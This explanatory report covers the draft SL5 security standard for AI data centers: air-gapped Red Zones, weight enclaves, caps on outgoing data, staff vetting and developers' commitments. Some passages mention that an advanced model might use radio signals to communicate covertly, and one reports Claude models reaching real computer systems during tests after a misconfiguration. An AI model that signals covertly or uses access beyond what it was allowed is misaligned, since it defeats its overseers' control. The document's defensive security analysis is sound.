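In a core room design, a model's accelerators stay in ordinary halls. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, wants the accelerators behind shielded walls too. Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They want US AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

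In March 2026 the task force released version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and updated it in June. The draft assumes the attacker RAND assigned to SL5, who has about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its 43 controls add to a general catalog of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This version focuses on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce, and leaves much of SL5 for later.

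Nobody has to follow the draft Security Level 5 standard. The nearest government document, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), is also a draft and makes only basic recommendations. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reviews existing standards. It treats frontier training sites as a separate class because so much value is in one place, which attracts both foreign states and sophisticated insiders.

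### The network, the enclave and the door

Under the draft, the computers that develop and run the protected models form a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Every machine on it must be in a "Red Zone", a space that meets ICD 705 and has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, radio shielding, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. The ICD 705 alarm limits of 5 and 15 minutes also apply. The network can link Red Zones in different cities if the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

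The weights stay in smaller areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave must be inside a single facility and may not connect directly to enclaves at other facilities. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. The task force calls the enclaves air-gapped, which normally means cut off from other networks, but a narrow, controlled link still lets requests in and answers out. Hardware limits how fast data can leave through that link, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. The racks have their own shielding against stray radio signals, partly because the task force thinks an advanced model could use such signals to communicate covertly.

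People enter a Red Zone through a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect anyone following close behind. The draft sorts jobs into five tiers by the access they give. Only the top tier, the weight custodians, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A custodian must escort everyone else, including a vendor's engineer, for the whole visit. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must also approve operations on the weights.

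### Which controls depend on the place

For each control, the table compares a remote American site and a foreign site with one near an American city.

| Control | Remote American site | Foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connections | Unaffected, but repairs take longer | Harder if local law requires access for officials |
| Cap on outgoing data | Unaffected | Unaffected while the operator controls the hardware |
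| Enclave inside one facility | Easier, with more land and power | Easier for the same reason, but one raid could reach all of it |
| Radio shielding | Slightly easier, because listeners are farther away | Harder, because the host state can listen from next door |
| Answering alarms in 5 or 15 minutes | Harder without on-site guards | Depends on who employs the guards |
| Entry vestibules | Unaffected | Unaffected, except against officials with a court order |
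| Five vetting tiers | Harder, with few applicants nearby | Much harder |
| Two-person rule and escorts | Harder, since they need more custodians | Harder |
| Chips that prove what software they run | Unaffected | Unaffected, and more valuable |

Distance weakens radio signals, but far less than shielding does. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from the middle of the Stokes County site would be about 750 times weaker at the fence, 0.85 miles away, than at a van 50 meters away. The draft's shielded racks should weaken it by a factor of 10 billion, so an operator still needs them even if the nearest public road is a mile away.

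Repairs take longer because the draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from Red Zones, which also have no outside connection. A technician can't show a faulty part to its manufacturer over video, and the manufacturer can't diagnose it remotely. Someone has to travel to the site, which may take a day, or the operator has to stock more spare parts.

Under the draft, researchers wouldn't have to move to a remote site. The network can span several cities, so they could work from a Red Zone in San Francisco while the accelerators are in west Texas. They would have to stop working from home on anything that touches the protected models.

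Local law can make a remote site easier to secure. The task force names California and Illinois as states where privacy laws may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. A company might therefore be able to monitor custodians more closely at a campus in another state than at an office in Silicon Valley.

Remote attestation may be the most valuable control for a site abroad. A chip measures the software it started with and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Headquarters checks the signature and releases the keys that decrypt the model weights only if the software is the approved version. This works equally well at any distance. Because attestation doesn't show who is near the rack, the draft also calls for chips that detect tampering and may erase their data in response.

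Certification is probably the weakest point for any distant site. The task force would let the company's own security chief or site manager certify a Red Zone, and it lists whether this gives real assurance as an open question. The optimistic reports on Y-12 also relied on the contractors' self-assessments. An operator that wants outsiders to trust a campus hundreds of miles away should pay an independent assessor to visit.

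### Two terabytes through a narrow link

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send them out in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. (That is just over the six months that the January 2025 export rule used as its threshold.)

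Neither calculation depends on the distance to the nearest town. Deputies 30 minutes away would arrive after the fast transfer had finished. The slow transfer would take long enough for an investigator to fly in from anywhere in the world, if somebody noticed it.

The task force points out that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the enclave legitimately needs to send. This condition holds for a research team. At about 4 bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, far more than a few thousand researchers could read.

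If a campus served the public and each of its 100,000 accelerators produced 1,000 tokens a second, it would need 3.2 gigabits per second to send its answers. A thief who took over that link could copy the weights in 83 minutes. The task force suggests, among other measures, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the tokens, the campus would need only 320 megabits per second, and the theft would take 14 hours, which is enough time for a person to react but not for a slow investigation. In 2025 Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a company could keep serving its models at all under SL5.

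Extra copies of the model also weaken the cap. If ten enclaves hold the same model and an attacker controls all of them, each can send a different tenth of it, and the time to steal the whole model falls from 185 days to 18.5. A company that spreads its model over many sites should therefore set a lower limit at each one or monitor the total sent from all of them.

The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive in their pocket. A car that carries 2 terabytes for ten hours moves data at an average of 440 megabits per second, 440 times as fast as the capped link. Searches at the door therefore matter as much as the cap.

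The operator also has to use the road. Suppose it sends a copy of the model's state to another enclave by courier once a day. If an attack destroyed the campus, the developer would lose half a day of training on average. In the earlier example of a campus with 100,000 accelerators, that is $2.4 million of machine time. The courier has to travel farther from a remote site, but encryption makes a stolen drive nearly worthless as long as the keys travel separately.

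### Ten people for one two-person post

Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five people, as it does for a guard post, so a two-person post takes about ten. Under the draft, anyone who staffs the post without an escort has to be a custodian, and custodians are in the tier that is hardest to fill.

Custodians would also have to escort vendors' technicians. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day. If half of those required an hour's work by a technician, custodians would spend a total of 27 hours a day escorting. That would take about six more people, or fewer if the two on post could double as escorts.

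A single Red Zone would then need 16 custodians. A campus with five Red Zones and the same total number of repairs would need 56. At $100,000 each, those 56 custodians would cost $5.6 million a year, only slightly more than keeping ten armed guards on duty.

Finding them would be harder than paying them. If one applicant in ten had the skills and passed the vetting, filling 56 jobs would take 560 applicants, almost a fifth of Shackelford County's population. The operator could instead recruit across the country and fly crews in, as offshore oil companies do. Crews who worked 12-hour shifts for two weeks and then took two weeks off would average 42 hours a week, so the post would still need about ten people.

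### Five tiers of vetting, and their limits

The draft's screening tiers, called sensitivity levels (SenL), run from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians. Everyone fills out a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company checks it against sources that private firms can lawfully use. At the top two tiers, the company also interviews the candidate and references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the bottom tier and every 13 months at the top.

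Employees with more access have more obligations. From SenL-3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also report travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that apply after they leave the company. These rules fit the known insider cases better than a one-time background check does. Ding would have had to report his job offer and his trips to China, for example. But people who mean to betray a company can choose not to report, so the rules mainly give the company a set of disclosures to check against other records.

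The task force admits that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need the government's help against an attacker this strong. A later wording of the control, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two options. In the first, the government investigates staff under a formal partnership, which would give the strongest assurance but might require a new law. The second is the five-tier system, which companies can run alone.

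The draft Security Level 5 standard leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard. Thiergart says that restricting the jobs to Americans isn't realistic for the industry as a whole, because many AI companies have a very high share of foreign technical staff and US clearances take too long. At a foreign campus, the host government has the best records on local applicants, but a developer that fears that government's intelligence service can't rely on the government to say which applicants work for it.

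### RAND's design for a data center with few people

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a more radical plan for purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models. They would strictly separate parts of the system and use data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. The facilities would run fixed software, limit connections and admit few people.

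A data center that handles user queries has to receive and send data, so it presumably needs one diode for each direction. Weights can't leave through the incoming diode, so the designers can concentrate on checking and limiting the data that leaves through the outgoing one.

In March, Comer and Young (2026) presented what looks like a related design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They used a safety engineering method that starts from the losses the owner can't accept, rather than from a list of attacks, and works back to the design. They then removed every step and feature the center could do without. The resulting site has minimal staff, tight limits on what may enter, and service that may be slow or intermittent. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". This criticism applies at least partly to the draft SL5 standard, which adds controls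 to an existing catalog.

Low staffing needs should suit a remote site. With fixed software and no daily visitors, an operator needs fewer local custodians, and anyone trying to recruit an insider has fewer people to approach. A room that nobody opens for weeks can also have doors that take much longer to open. The campus in the earlier example relied on deputies 30 minutes away, so it needed barriers that would hold for an hour. Such barriers are plausible for a vault but hard to arrange in a hall where technicians come and go all day.

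Whether leaving broken machines alone saves money depends on the size of the site. Suppose 10% of accelerators fail each year, roughly the repair rate assumed above, and a crew visits every three months. On average, 1.25% of the accelerators would then be out of service. The table values each accelerator at $2 an hour and compares the resulting loss with the $1 million a year that a two-person post would cost.

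| Size of site | Machine time lost by waiting for repairs | Cost of a permanent two-person post |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 accelerators | $220,000 a year | $1 million a year |
| 100,000 accelerators | $22 million a year | $1 million a year |

The nearly empty data center therefore makes sense for a small facility with valuable models, but much less sense for a campus as large as those now being built in Texas and Louisiana.

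The facility can't train new models, and its fixed software makes it slow to adopt new ones. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit general use and recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a slightly odd fit if the center's service is intermittent, as it is in Comer and Young's version. An agency would probably need at least two centers, each with its own copy of the weights.

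An empty building would also be vulnerable to sabotage. Its chillers and transformers would still be outdoors, and fewer people would be around to notice someone approaching them.

### What developers now promise

Anthropic's public commitments are the most relevant to insiders. Anthropic lists preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among the areas where it must improve quickly. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's safety policy now requires protection against insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic said that the earlier protections it introduced in May 2025 included limits on outgoing bandwidth and two-person approval for access to weights, which are simpler versions of two controls in the SL5 draft.

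Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also used RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened physical security at its data centers and blocked outgoing connections by default. None of these commitments appears to specify a guard count, response time or staffing rule for a remote campus.

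On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay is mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment.

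Amodei puts the leading American companies no more than a few months apart, so a company that gives up six weeks is taking security seriously. But even one secure room usually takes a year or more to finish, so any improvement by January is more likely to be in software, access rules or staffing than in buildings.

Outsiders can't check much of this. There seems to be no public rating of physical security at any developer's sites. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no company better than a C+ in its December 2025 safety index, but the grade covers much more than security. The blogger thezvi approved of Anthropic's new insider rules, but he reviewed only a policy document.

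Better evidence may come from embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them and wants a law making them part of the rules for the whole industry. If their job included the campuses, they could check guard rosters and broken cameras as well as models. They would add to the number of people with access, so the company would have to vet them like its own staff.

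One recent failure supports the draft's rule against outside connections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. A misconfiguration at an outside testing company had given the models internet access. A mistake in the settings can't connect a machine to the internet if no cable or radio link leads there, which is why the task force wants physical separation. Thiergart argues that companies should treat the models as a new kind of insider threat. A campus in Virginia needs the same protection against that threat as one in Kenya.

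### Cost, speed and unfinished chips

An AI company may reasonably ask why it should pay to stop a billion-dollar attack that nobody has publicly documented. Security experts are also divided on whether such defenses are worth the money. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible projects. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, but neither made the top six for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they sell security services the paper recommends, but that conflict of interest mostly concerns testing and auditing.

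Supporters answer that the government should share the cost. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that no single company can justify commercially. Thiergart suggests tying cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to a company's security level. That could work especially well for remote campuses, since companies go there for power. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

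The task force argues that a company that builds ordinary halls now can't quickly add shielded rooms or new chips later, so some spending today keeps the option open, even if the company never uses it. This is convincing for the cheaper preparations, such as leaving space for vestibules and guard posts, but less so for fitting out a whole campus to version 0.1 of a standard that the task force expects to revise substantially.

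Speed is probably a bigger worry for developers than cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top security levels to change how organizations work, though they expect protecting weights to change it less than protecting research ideas. Thiergart says the strict compartments of secret government programs would make AI companies too slow to compete. The task force addresses this by putting the tightest rules only on the enclaves. Elsewhere on the protected network, researchers and AI models could still run experimental code inside confined machines without a full review.

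That would preserve much, but not all, of the freedom to experiment. The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so an engineer with a failing training run would have to test and sign each fix before trying it, and the accelerators might sit idle in the meantime. Training one model across several campuses would be even harder because their enclaves can't connect directly. The task force lists this as an unsolved problem.

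The draft also depends on chips that may not be ready in time. Accelerators would have to block the host computer from reading their memory, encrypt traffic between chips and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finish a chip's design, and the task force says it doesn't know whether suitable chips will arrive by its target date. It advises negotiating with chipmakers during the design stage, then testing a sample before accepting delivery. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, extends the concern to other components. It asks the Commerce Department to map data center supply chains and discourage buying components from China.

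Part of the missing hardware is coming in Nvidia's Rubin generation, which extends encryption to a whole rack, according to VentureBeat. The same article cites a survey in which only 18% of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots. Encryption between chips also doesn't prove that a chip would withstand months in a hostile laboratory. That matters most abroad, where a host state could seize the machines and attack them at length.

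RAND works around unfinished technology by proposing small inference centers, which it argues could be built now with proven components because they do so little. On the larger effort, Thiergart thinks the industry is about three years late, but that even partial progress would make attacks far more expensive. An operator with a campus already under construction can start with the cap on outgoing data, since the cap doesn't require new walls or more staff.
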